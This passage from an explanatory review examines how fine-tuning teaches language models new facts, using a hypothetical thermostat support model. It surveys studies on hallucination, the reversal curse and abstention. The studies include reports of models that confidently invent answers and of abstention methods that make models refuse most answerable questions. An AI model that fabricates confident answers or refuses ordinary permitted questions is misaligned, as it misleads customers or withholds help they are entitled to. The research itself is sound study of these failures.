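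Training first on exercises that made the model reproduce the documents, and then on the pairs, added up to another 7.7 points. Part of this gain came from training for longer. In four of the eight combinations, Kou and colleagues also tried using the same amount of training for more passes through the pairs. Including the document stage gave better results in three of the four.

Despite these gains, Llama-3.2-3B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 50.8% to 11.2% after training on the pairs alone. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required form, though it may also have lost other abilities.

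### Which questions to write

Ratnakar, Talasila and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond QA Pairs*, recommend fine-tuning on conceptual questions over factual ones. They had GPT-4 Turbo write question-answer pairs from the websites of a company that runs data centers. A classifier sorted the pairs into 5,000 conceptual ones, such as "What is a patch panel?", and 5,000 factual ones, such as how many of the company's data centers are in California. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B with LoRA on each set, and three other models graded the answers. All three gave higher average marks to the model trained on conceptual questions, by 0.4 to 0.6 points.

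However, each model was tested only on the type of question it was trained on. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2 could surely describe roughly what a patch panel is, but it could not have had information about how many a particular building has. The gap may only show that conceptual questions are easier. If the thermostat company followed this advice, it would train the model on what a thermostat does and leave out the blinking red light, which is the kind of thing customers will ask about.

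Ratnakar and colleagues make a stronger case for a different use of fine-tuning. They trained the same model on 1,000 examples in which the prompt lists products and a customer's requirements, and the answer names the best product. The trained model chose correctly in 70 of 100 tests, and the untrained one in 30. The prompt included the product descriptions, so the model only had to learn how to choose. The team concludes that LoRA suits tasks of this kind better than storing facts, partly because it mostly changes attention layers, while facts are thought to reside in MLP layers. However, LoRA can be configured to adapt either kind of layer.

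They also tried to improve their training answers by having a model rewrite them using passages from the whole corpus. The search step often found the wrong passages. Two of the three graders then gave lower marks to the model trained on the rewritten answers.

### Numbers are harder than categories

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, numerical facts were consistently harder for Gemini to learn than categorical ones, such as which fossil is often found beside another. The gap was especially wide when the model trained on articles. Emotional facts, such as how a baker feels when her dough rises, were at least as easy to learn as categorical ones.

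When the models gave a wrong number, it was nearly always about the right size but seldom close to the correct answer. For example, one model said 912 people had donated to a fictional legal campaign, when the answer was 578. It seems to have learned only what sort of number fits the question.

Zhao and colleagues say they have no convincing explanation for the gap. One possibility is that numbers contain more information. Picking one number out of 1,000 equally likely ones takes about 10 bits, while picking one of eight plausible emotions takes 3. A model that has learned nothing also has some chance of correctly guessing that a baker is pleased with her dough, but it will almost never guess the number of donors. Lucky guesses could therefore account for some of the apparent difference in learning.

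This matters a good deal for a product manual, which is full of temperature ranges, error codes and part numbers. If a model answers six months instead of nine, the wording is just as confident, and a customer has no way to spot the mistake.

### More facts, lower accuracy

When the team increased the number of facts from 20 to 200 and then to about 4,000, accuracy fell roughly as a power law, even though they increased the training text in proportion. In Raghavendra and colleagues' power law, accuracy rose with more examples, because arithmetic examples all train the same skill, while each new fact about a referee is another thing to remember.

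The curve rests on only three sizes, and the two larger ones on a single training run each. It also conflicts with *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, in which a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, recalled between 98% and 100% of its facts whether it had trained on 10 or 10,000. That test repeated the training questions word for word, whereas Zhao and colleagues used a range of tests. Training on more facts may harm a model's ability to find a fact from an unfamiliar prompt more than its ability to store it, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. The thermostat company's 1,000 facts are in the middle of the range where the two studies disagree.

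### How much practice each fact gets

Zhao and colleagues' results are hard to apply to a small project mainly because each fact received so much training. Their 777 pairs covered 20 facts, or about 39 pairs per fact, and training lasted 100 epochs, so Gemini was trained on each fact nearly 3,900 times. In ten epochs, the thermostat model is trained on its one pair about the battery life only ten times. That pair has fewer than 100 characters, compared with about 10,000 for each of Gemini's facts.

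An earlier study gives a better idea of what happens with one pair per fact. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, tested the fine-tuning services that OpenAI and Google sell, where a customer uploads examples and the provider does the training. They used 50 facts from September 2024 news stories and 150 facts about 25 fictional people with names like Falekefud Rabajevu. They left most settings at their defaults and trained for up to 30 epochs. Afterwards they asked both the original questions and reworded ones:

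| Model | News, original | News, reworded | People, original | People, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 98% | 100% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 66% | 99% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 56% | 91% | 19% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6% | 0% | 5% | 1% |

Wu and colleagues see these results as a major shortcoming of the services. The figures may slightly overstate performance, since they report each model's best score across the different training lengths. But the reworded news questions also came with different instructions and without the "Question" and "Answer" labels used in training, so some of the drop may come from the change of format.

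Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash learned almost nothing in the table's results, although Zhao and colleagues taught facts to the same two models with considerable success. The models can evidently learn new facts, so the difference must lie in the amount of training or the settings. Wu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned Gemini models mostly kept replying that they knew of no such person, and suspect that Google's fine-tuning was too weak to overcome the models' earlier training to decline such questions. Raghavendra and colleagues had much the same problem when they tried to teach recent news to Llama-3 8B Instruct.

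But the number of repetitions can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4o mini did very well with at most 30 passes through the same pairs. The cause is hard to determine because OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method. Wu and colleagues suggest that smaller models may memorise new information more easily. Jan and colleagues' results are evidence against this, because accuracy on reworded questions after question-answer training rose from 38% in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 72% in the 72-billion-parameter version.

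The length of training also matters. OpenAI's models could recite most of their training answers after 10 to 20 epochs, but they kept improving on reworded questions until the thirtieth. A developer who stops once the model can repeat its training answers may stop too early.

Replacing old knowledge was harder than adding new knowledge. Wu and colleagues invented new names for functions in Scikit-Learn, a popular programming library, and taught them to the models. GPT-4o mini could recite every new name but used the right one in only 18% of coding tasks, and the other two OpenAI models did so in 6%. On real changes to medical guidelines, the three models correctly answered between 30% and 54% of questions about example patients. If the thermostat company renames a menu option in a software update, its model will probably keep using the old name, at least if that name was common in the model's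 original training data.

No one appears to have repeated Zhao and colleagues' full set of experiments on small open models, so the closest match to the thermostat company's plan is probably Jan and colleagues' result for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model the company uses. After fine-tuning on one question-answer pair per fact, it answered 38% of reworded questions correctly. Style alone can't explain that score, because most models of this size answered well under a tenth correctly before fine-tuning. At that rate, though, more than six in ten customers would get a wrong answer. Writing several differently worded pairs for each fact would bring the company closer to the conditions in which Gemini did well.

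### Facts the model can recite but not use

Even Gemini, despite extensive training, did poorly on reasoning tests, where answering requires a learned fact that the question doesn't directly ask for. Training on worked examples of this reasoning helped more than any other format, but accuracy stayed fairly low, and the models trained this way were worse at direct questions.

The test itself may be partly to blame. One of the team's reasoning examples is a question about how many members of Australia's parliament a High Commissioner might realistically aim to meet in four years. The expected reasoning includes the fact that a fictional High Commissioner met 107, but a sensible person could answer without having heard of him. The team checked that a model could answer the test questions with the facts in the prompt, but they acknowledge that including the facts gives the model a strong hint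 about which one to use.

The failures that Wu and colleagues found are harder to explain away. GPT-4o learned that a fictional person called Zihipel weighs 189 pounds and gave that figure when asked, but it answered no when asked whether Zihipel weighs over 150 pounds. On yes-or-no questions of this kind, GPT-4o mini improved only from 38% to 45%, although it could recite all the facts. On questions that compared two people, no model improved meaningfully.

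Small models also recall new facts better than they use them. Jan and colleagues asked both direct questions and broader ones that drew on the facts, such as which US presidents have faced an assassination attempt. Llama-3.2-3B got 61% of the direct questions right but only 30% of the broader ones, and Qwen2.5-3B got 45% and 21%. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Qwen2.5-1.5B recalled 99.8% of 1,000 new facts but correctly answered only 7.8% of questions that required it to chain two of them together.

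This is much worse than Llama-3 8B did on two-step news questions, perhaps because those questions needed only one new fact. A question about the father of a singer in the news combines a new fact with one the model probably knew already. The Qwen questions combine two new facts, as do Wu and colleagues' comparisons. Most customers' questions are presumably of the easier kind. For example, working out when batteries fitted in January will run out takes one new fact and some familiar arithmetic. The Zihipel example suggests that a model can fail even on these easier questions.

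A model can also use a fact where it doesn't apply. OpenAI's models learned that the temperature at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on September 8, 2024 was 103 degrees. When asked the same question about a future date, GPT-4o still answered 103. The right response to the news questions with altered dates was to decline, but no model declined more than 10% of the time. GPT-4o mini, the best learner of the five, declined 4% of the time. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning the models had learned the training questions too rigidly. But the Gemini models, which had hardly learned the facts at all, declined only 2% of the time. The training prompts also included an instruction to reply with a word or a short phrase, which may have made the models less likely to decline.

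## The case that it teaches the model to answer whether or not it knows

A third view is that fine-tuning teaches the model to answer every question confidently, because every training question comes with a confident answer. This would explain why Wu and colleagues' models so rarely declined the news questions with altered dates. A model could pick up this habit along with a style and some facts, so the view is compatible with the other two. But it also predicts that the less a model knew about the training answers beforehand, the more it will invent afterwards, even if every training answer is true.

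### Imitating someone who knows more

The best-known version of the argument comes from John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT. He presented it in a public lecture at Berkeley on April 19, 2023. Berkeley News covered the lecture in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*, and the technology news site The Decoder summarised it.

Schulman described supervised fine-tuning as behaviour cloning, which means training a model to reproduce what a demonstrator does. In this picture, the model's knowledge is a graph of facts from its original training, and fine-tuning teaches it how to use that graph. Suppose a training question asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the answer is "Sci-Fi". If the graph already contains that fact, the model only learns to state what it knows. If another question asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo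 and the graph doesn't contain the answer, "Solo", the model learns to answer without knowing.

Whether a training pair encourages invention therefore depends on what the model has already learned, which the people who write the pairs usually can't see. The thermostat company's staff could check all 1,000 answers against the manual and still teach the model to guess. Schulman expected the same problem when developers train a small model on ChatGPT's answers, because the small model has learned less than the one it copies.

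The argument predates the talk. It appears in a forum post called *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, which readers were citing by December 2021. According to the post, a model trained to imitate a demonstrator who knows more than it does has to guess the missing information and then act as confidently as if it had seen it. The same problem arises with differences in skill. For example, a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrator will still use a calculator as rarely as the demonstrator does. The post also points out that the model gives no sign that it is guessing.

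### The guess with the lowest loss

The training loss determines what the guess should be. Suppose 50 of the company's pairs ask how to turn on some feature. The answer is the settings menu in 30 of them, the phone app in 15 and a button on the side in 5. If the model can't tell which feature goes with which answer, it has to give all 50 questions the same probabilities. Counting each answer as one token, its average loss is

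loss = −Σ f(a) × ln p(a)

Here f(a) is the share of the 50 questions with answer a, and p(a) is the probability the model gives that answer. The loss is lowest when p(a) = f(a) for every answer. Any other p raises the loss by the KL divergence between f and p.

| What the model does | Settings | App | Button | "I don't know" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the training frequencies | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0.90 |
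| Treats the three answers as equally likely | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 1.10 |
| Says "I don't know" a fifth of the time | 48% | 24% | 8% | 20% | 1.12 |
| Nearly always picks the commonest answer | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0% | 1.85 |

Suppose a customer now asks how to turn on "pollen mode", which the thermostat doesn't have. The name is no more unfamiliar to the model than the real ones were, so the model uses the same probabilities. If it always picks the most probable answer, it will greet every such customer cheerfully and send them to the settings menu. If it samples, it will send 60% there, 30% to the app and 10% to the side button. It won't answer that pollen mode doesn't exist, because the training data has no answers like that.

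Answering "I don't know" a fifth of the time adds 0.22 (−ln 0.8) to the loss, however little the model has learned. The derivation assumes that the model can't tell the 50 questions apart. After ten epochs it may have memorised every answer, and its loss would then be far below 0.90. In that case the formula no longer predicts how the model answers questions about pollen mode, but nothing in the training has made it more likely to answer "I don't know" either.

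### Copying the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) call this answer an intelligent "blind guess". In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, they tested whether models fall back on it by fine-tuning Llama-2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the model gave the correct answer a low probability before fine-tuning.

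In one training set, the answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, the answers to familiar questions were spread the same way, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. The models trained on these two sets both favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards equal probabilities for all four letters and the second towards 50% B and 50% C. The training sets differed only in their unfamiliar examples, so those examples must have determined how the models guessed on unfamiliar questions.

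The team then used TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers, and measured unfamiliarity by how many of 12 sampled answers were wrong. They trained three models:

| Training answers | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| All true | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, true answers for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
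| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | No change with familiarity |

The third model is the important control because it was trained on as many refusals as the second but didn't learn when to use them. If the company scattered "I don't know" at random among its product answers, its model would probably refuse at random.

The habit also affects the amount of detail in longer answers. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on plot summaries and found that it gave about as much detail on obscure titles as on famous ones, but less of it was true. For *Sam and Friends*, a title on which the original model made many errors, the fine-tuned model's summary described a small yellow dog living with a boy named Jimmy. The team then continued with reinforcement learning, using a scoring model that gave low scores to claims it didn't classify as true. The share of true facts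 rose from 45% to 80% for plots and from 47% to 64% for biographies. The new summary of *Sam and Friends* described it only as a series of short films with puppets.

These experiments started from a model without instruction tuning, so it had no trained habit of declining to answer for fine-tuning to remove. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that their account fits completely unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones. The thermostat model's pretraining will have included a good deal of general text about thermostats, so many customers' questions will be partly familiar to it. Blind guessing might also explain some errors on facts the model once got right. Kaplan and colleagues tested this idea by training on name-like and random identifiers.

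### Unknown facts or missing refusals

Ordinary question-answer pairs could teach a model to answer whether or not it knows, because they contain facts it doesn't know or because they contain no refusals. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, separated these possible causes by holding the refusals constant.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base three times on general assistant data, each time with the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. Before training, they split the answers into single claims and asked the base model five differently worded questions about each factual claim. They counted a claim as known if the model could recall it fairly consistently. One training set kept only known claims, another kept equal numbers of known and unknown claims, and the third kept only unknown claims. The researchers then asked each fine-tuned model for biographies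 of 500 people and checked the claims in them against Wikipedia.

| Known claims in training | Refusals out of 500 | Share of claims supported | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three models were trained on 302 examples of refusals, but only the one trained on known claims refused often. This strongly supports Schulman's argument, though it covers one model and one dataset. The training answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims in the first set and 12.6 in the last, but it is hard to see why longer answers would lead to 200 more refusals.

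Leaving refusals out of the training data also matters. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with supervised examples and then reinforcement learning, and removed the unanswerable questions from one version. Here, "unanswerable" mostly means that a question lacks necessary information or has a false premise. For example, one problem asks for x² + y without defining y.

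The version trained without such questions refused 4.4% of unanswerable questions, down from 9.4% before training. Its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 67.5%, and its mistaken refusals fell from 18.8% to 0.5%. A company that tested only answerable questions would see a clear improvement.

When the training answers come from the model itself, fine-tuning seems to do little harm. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on their own answers to short factual questions. The share of wrong answers went from 66.0% to 66.1% for Qwen3-4B, and it changed by no more than about four percentage points for any model. Schulman's argument predicts this, because a model can't learn to go beyond its knowledge by copying itself. But the test is weak if the models already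 answered nearly every question, because there were then few refusals for fine-tuning to remove.

### Questions about things that don't exist

The thermostat company starts from a model whose developer may have taught it to decline some questions, and it may have learned this after supervised fine-tuning. Becker and colleagues tested the public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on the same 500 biographies. The model refused 9 after its supervised stage, 200 after training on preferences between answers, and 229 after reinforcement learning. The company may undo some of this later training by adding another supervised stage at the end, and Pletenev and colleagues saw refusals fall after LoRA training.

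In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this loss in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA on either HotpotQA, which contains factual questions that take several steps to answer, or MedMCQA, which contains medical exam questions. Its honesty, which they measured by how well it refused unanswerable questions, fell substantially during training on HotpotQA. After training, they measured the gap between how often it refused unanswerable questions and how often it refused answerable ones. The gap would be 100 points for a model that refused every unanswerable question and answered all the others.

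| Unanswerable questions | Gap after HotpotQA | Gap after MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| About invented concepts | 13.8 | 20.6 |
| With a real noun replaced by an invented one | 17.1 | 29.6 |
| With a false premise | 23.3 | 28.6 |
| With no known answer | 50.1 | 48.1 |

The fine-tuned models were still fairly good at recognising questions that nobody can answer. They were much worse at telling an invented concept from a real one, which the thermostat model would have to do if asked about pollen mode. A company that tested its model on unsolved mysteries could get a misleadingly good impression of it.

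Shi and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model can still recognise the limits of its knowledge but has stopped expressing them. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal states that could separate answerable questions from those with false premises. A classifier trained on the original model's states also worked on the fine-tuned model. Training the fine-tuned model on examples of appropriate refusal for 60 weight updates restored much of the lost honesty.

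The quick recovery is good evidence that refusing is largely a habit, and that a model can relearn it about as easily as a greeting. The classifier is less convincing evidence, because it may be responding to how false-premise questions are worded. Recognising an absurd question is also different from recognising that a plausible feature isn't in the manual.

If fine-tuning mostly damages the model's ability to say it doesn't know, a small repair might be enough. Shi and colleagues reset selected neurons to their values before fine-tuning and adjusted them to work with the rest of the network. In a model fine-tuned on HotpotQA, this widened the gap on invented concepts from 13.8 to 35.8 points, while accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 30.65% to 30.3%. *Don't Make It Up* (2025) instead tries to prevent the damage during fine-tuning by limiting how far the model's internal activations drift and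 adding a KL-divergence penalty on examples with altered names.

### Relabelling what the model doesn't know

Schulman's remedy starts with examples in which the answer expresses uncertainty, challenges a premise or admits a mistake. R-Tuning, a method from 2023, builds such examples automatically. It asks the model each training question before fine-tuning and adds an expression of uncertainty to the answers for questions the model gets wrong. This approach resembles the one used for Kang and colleagues' second TriviaQA model, where it worked well. However, R-Tuning can make a model refuse far too often on questions unlike those in training.

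In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) applied R-Tuning to Llama3-8B-Instruct using fill-in-the-blank facts. Accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.5% on similar questions, from 68.4% to 26.3% on TriviaQA, and from 65.3% to 14.6% on science exam questions. Answers the model marked as unsure counted as refusals, so it may still have known many of the answers.

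*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) found a similar problem in Llama 3.2-3B. After R-Tuning, the model marked every question about an invented concept as unknown, but it also marked 94% of the answerable questions as unknown. The paper proposes a more gradual method that samples five answers to each training question. If all five are correct, the example gets full weight in the loss. If none are correct, it gets a sixth of that weight, and the model still trains on the correct answer but with an "I don't know" marker after it.

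With this method, the model marked 67% of questions about invented concepts and 50% of answerable questions. It did much better on questions like those in its training data. On a science test, its accuracy was almost the same as after ordinary fine-tuning, and it wrongly marked 3.7% of its correct answers, compared with 44.4% for R-Tuning. But on medical questions, it wrongly marked 21.6% of its correct answers.

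Asaria and colleagues found that the sorting doesn't require correct answers. They averaged the log-probabilities a model gave to the tokens of its own answer, and trained it to say "I'm not sure" where this average was low. They compared this method with an R-Tuning-style one that used correct answers, and detected no difference in errors when both answered about the same share of questions.

With either method, the models gave far fewer correct answers. When the untrained Llama-3.1-8B answered everything, it got about 55 questions in 100 right and 45 wrong. After training, it answered only 38, getting about 32 right and 6 wrong. Qwen3-4B went from about 34 right and 66 wrong to 7 right and 2 wrong. The method also can't detect wrong answers that the model gives with confidence.

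Becker and colleagues removed claims the model did not know from the training answers and substituted a refusal when too little was left. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, this raised refusals on invented concepts from 44% to 66%. The precision they report implies that refusals on comparable real concepts also rose, from about 12% to 27%.

A company that wants to teach new facts has a more basic problem with these methods. Nearly all of its training answers are unfamiliar to the model, or the company would have little reason to fine-tune. R-Tuning would train the thermostat model to express doubt about most of the manual. Becker and colleagues' method would delete most of the answers, and the weighting method would train on new facts at a sixth of full strength. The company would do better to keep its 1,000 answers and add questions about features that don't exist, with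 replies saying the manual doesn't mention them. The model would then have to distinguish names it has just learned from names it has never seen, which is harder than the task in any of these studies.

### Putting a price on "I don't know"

Schulman thought supervised examples could teach a model how to express uncertainty but not when to express it, and proposed using reinforcement learning to teach it when. The rewards used in that training determine how sure the model should be before it answers. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave models 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and r points for "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 points on average, so it should answer only when p is above (1 + r)/2.

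With r = −0.5, the threshold is 25%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so answering "I don't know" never scores better on average than guessing. On four-option medical questions, neither of the two models in the study gave that answer. With r = 0.3, the threshold is 65%, and Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct, a small IBM model that was right less than half the time, answered "I don't know" to every question.

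Qwen3-4B declined to answer 41% of questions at the same setting. Compared with the untrained model, its wrong answers fell from 27.3% to 10.3%, but its correct answers also fell, from 65.4% to 48.0%. It lost about one correct answer for each wrong one it avoided, though the exact ratio is uncertain because the test set had only about 100 questions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the model is used. A customer who gets no answer about battery life can look it up, but one who gets a wrong answer about wiring could damage a boiler.

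An and Xu used a reward based on how well a model's answers agree. The model gives ten answers to a question and marks each one as sure or unsure. It gets one reward for marking an answer sure when at least five of the ten share it, or unsure when fewer do, and another for being correct. Llama3-8B-Instruct then scored 61.7% on TriviaQA, far above its 26.3% after R-Tuning, and was also better at choosing when to abstain. But its accuracy on Natural Questions still fell from 37.1% to 21.7%.

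Liang and colleagues' full method, which included unanswerable questions, probably achieved the best trade-off among these results. Refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, while refusals of answerable questions rose only from 18.8% to 20.4% and accuracy on answerable questions improved by 8.4 points. The reward penalized mistaken refusals, which reached 36.2% without that penalty. Much of the gain came from supervised training alone, after which the model refused 51.9% of unanswerable questions and 17.3% of answerable ones.

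Putting five worked examples in the untrained model's prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised refusals to 59.2%. The model evidently had most of the ability already, and its starting score may have been low partly because it had no example of the form of refusal the test required. Adding examples to a prompt takes little effort, but it may stop working after fine-tuning. When Shi and colleagues put examples in the prompt of their HotpotQA model, its gap on invented concepts shrank from 13.8 points to 3.3.

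## Whether the learned facts can be used beyond the trained wording

The thermostat company's model should reply "I don't know" only when the manual doesn't cover the subject. Otherwise, it needs to give the right fact however a customer words the question. Repeating trained answers is consistent with having learned either facts or a style. But a model that has learned a fact should also answer correctly when the customer rewords the question, asks it in reverse, or asks about something that follows from the fact. If the model has only learned which words follow which question, it should fail as the wording moves away from the training pair.

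### Thirty-nine function names

The experiment closest to the company's plan is *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, the study of Lamini's documentation in which many correct answers included extra details. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, Meta's 2023 model, on 1,260 question-answer pairs about Lamini's software library. They trained for four epochs at rank 64 with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing each frozen weight in 4 bits.

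GPT-4 graded 43.88% of the model's test answers as correct, 37.75% as correct with extra details and 18.36% as wrong. These percentages match 43, 37 and 18 answers out of 98, although the test set has 140 questions. The model's answers averaged 86 words, against 48 for the expected answers. They contained more domain terms (2.4 per answer against 1.6) only because they were longer, and had slightly fewer per hundred words.

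The model's success on about 80% of the test questions is weak evidence that it learned usable facts, because those questions closely resembled the training questions. The average similarity between a test question and its nearest training question was 0.89, where 1 means identical. The researchers also had GPT-4 merge pairs of test questions into 38 harder ones. The model got 76% of those right, but many were broad enough that a fluent general answer could satisfy them. A more specific one was whether Lamini can handle audio and video, and the model wrongly said yes.

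A stricter test used 39 names of functions and parameters that Llama-2 had probably never seen. A reader could guess what 23 of them do from the name alone, as with "add_data" and "cancel_job". The other 16, such as "test_cache" and "improve", are harder to guess. The researchers ran four tests in a row and dropped a name as soon as the model failed on it:

| Test | Guessable names passing (of 23) | Other names passing (of 16) |
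|---|---|---|
| Describe what the function does | 20 | 3 |
| Name the function, given a task | 9 | 0 |
| Pick its name from five similar ones | 1 | 0 |
| Relate it to a similar function in another product | 0 | 0 |

Someone who had never heard of Lamini could say that "add_data" adds data, so the model might have got the 20 passes in the first row without any training. The study reports no scores for the untuned model on either the function names or the ordinary test questions, so this can't be checked. The score of 3 out of 16 is more informative, and it is low. In the third test, guessing at random among five names would give about two passes in nine tries, so the single pass is no better than chance. That test was also harsh, because the alternatives GPT-4 supplied would have been good names for the same function. The zeros in the last row mean little, because only one function was left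 to test.

An IBM experiment shows why it matters to test a model before training as well as after. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the text of a technical manual about automating storage systems. The model answered 25.6% of questions about the manual correctly before training and 29.7% afterwards, so training accounted for only 4.1 percentage points, about a seventh of the final score.

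The Lamini study also covers only one old model and one small dataset, and its training was mild. The scaling factor a/r was 0.25, an eighth of the value in the LoRA studies by Pletenev and colleagues and by Heimann and Jacob. Training lasted only four epochs, whereas OpenAI's models in Wu and colleagues' tests kept improving on reworded questions until the thirtieth. Some of the failures on function names may therefore come from too little training rather than a limit on what fine-tuning can do.

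### Facts that work in one direction

The second of the four tests gave a description and asked for the name. If most training pairs had the name in the question and the explanation in the answer, this test reversed the order used in training. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" generally can't answer questions that start from B.

They invented celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 differently worded sentences about each. For one group of celebrities, every sentence put the name first. For another, every sentence put the description first. They then asked new questions in both directions:

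| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Even the probability the model gave to the right name was no higher than for a random name from the training set. So training on 30 paraphrases was enough for the model to recall many facts in new wording, but it didn't help in the reverse direction, because all 30 stated the fact in the same order. Order also mattered for Llama-1 models trained on instructions about how to answer particular questions. They scored above 80% when the training instruction put the question before the answer, and below 7% when it put the answer first.

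The training loss explains much of this, because it rewards a higher probability of the title given the name but not of the name given the title. These are separate predictions for the model, although people tend to treat them as one fact.

Newer small models still have this problem. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that Gemma-3 4B scored close to 0% on reversals after ordinary training, even though the training data showed many other facts in both directions. They then tried a method that blanks out parts of a sentence and has the model write the full sentence afterwards. This raised accuracy to 45.0% on invented celebrities, though these runs started from the instruction-tuned version of Gemma and the ordinary runs from the base version. When they never blanked out the name, accuracy fell back to 0%. Apparently the model has to practise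 producing the name before it can produce it on request.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the model's internal states for a fact and its reverse. The two states were far apart, and a simple classifier given the difference between two states couldn't tell whether they came from a fact and its reverse or from two unrelated facts. They conclude that the model stores the two directions separately, although their method would miss a more complicated connection.

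The remedies all train the model on facts in both directions. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does this mechanically, by reversing the order of the training text while keeping names and similar phrases intact. The thermostat company could simply write a second question-and-answer pair, so that the training data covers both what the blinking red light means and how the thermostat shows that fault.

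### Text the model knows by heart but can't answer from

A model can also fail to recall a learned fact even when the question goes in the same direction as the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, always in that order. The researchers trained small models from scratch on these biographies, for at least 540 passes, until the models could reproduce the facts almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people and tested them with the same questions about the other half.

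With one biography per person, the models could recite where someone worked but usually couldn't say it when asked. Trying different LoRA ranks, full fine-tuning and a larger model barely helped. Changing the biographies helped enormously:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, same sentence order | 41% |
| One wording, five sentence orders | 70% |
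| Five wordings, each in a shuffled order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts off the model's internal state at different points in a biography. In the model trained on single biographies, the classifier identified the employer only 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had learned roughly that someone born on that date in that city, who studied that subject at that university, works at this company. A question that gives only the person's name contains none of those details. After training on five shuffled versions of each biography, the classifier read all six facts almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them, so the model had attached them to the name.

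With single biographies, the model did fairly well only on the birth date, at 33%, which came straight after the name. Most of the thermostat pairs are similar, since the answer directly follows the question. The risk is greater for long answers. If every answer about the red light gives its meaning, then the reset procedure, then the warranty terms, the model may associate the warranty terms with the reset procedure rather than with the light. Based on the table, the company should vary the order of the facts as well as the wording.

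These models had at most 682 million parameters and were pretrained only on invented biographies, so the exact percentages won't carry over to Qwen2.5-1.5B. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained on the biographies and half of the questions together, instead of one after the other, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with only one biography per person. The company could therefore try mixing passages from its manual with its question-answer pairs.

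### The same facts in the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, largely ruled out the possibility that the models are just bad at this kind of reasoning. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either by fine-tuning it on a dataset or by putting the dataset in the prompt.

The model reversed facts about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities almost perfectly when the facts were in the prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning. The test offered four names, and the fine-tuned model scored below the 25% expected from guessing because it always favoured names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description.

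The gap was smaller on a richer dataset of articles about 110 categories of animals and objects with nonsense names. Having the articles in the prompt helped a little with rephrased facts, and more with reversals and with conclusions that follow from two facts. But the model got some reversals right with fine-tuning alone. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts gave it another way to reach the answer. A model that has learned that eagles have wings can associate them with birds without reversing "birds include eagles". A product manual is more like this dataset than like a list of unrelated celebrities, because its facts concern the same few parts and settings. The thermostat model may therefore do better on reversed questions than the near-zero scores suggest.

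The team then put the dataset in a model's prompt, had the model write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning set. This closed most of the gap, and the fine-tuned model often did better than the one with the facts in its prompt. The experiments used only one model, and the nonsense words may have made the prompts harder to reason about than ordinary text.

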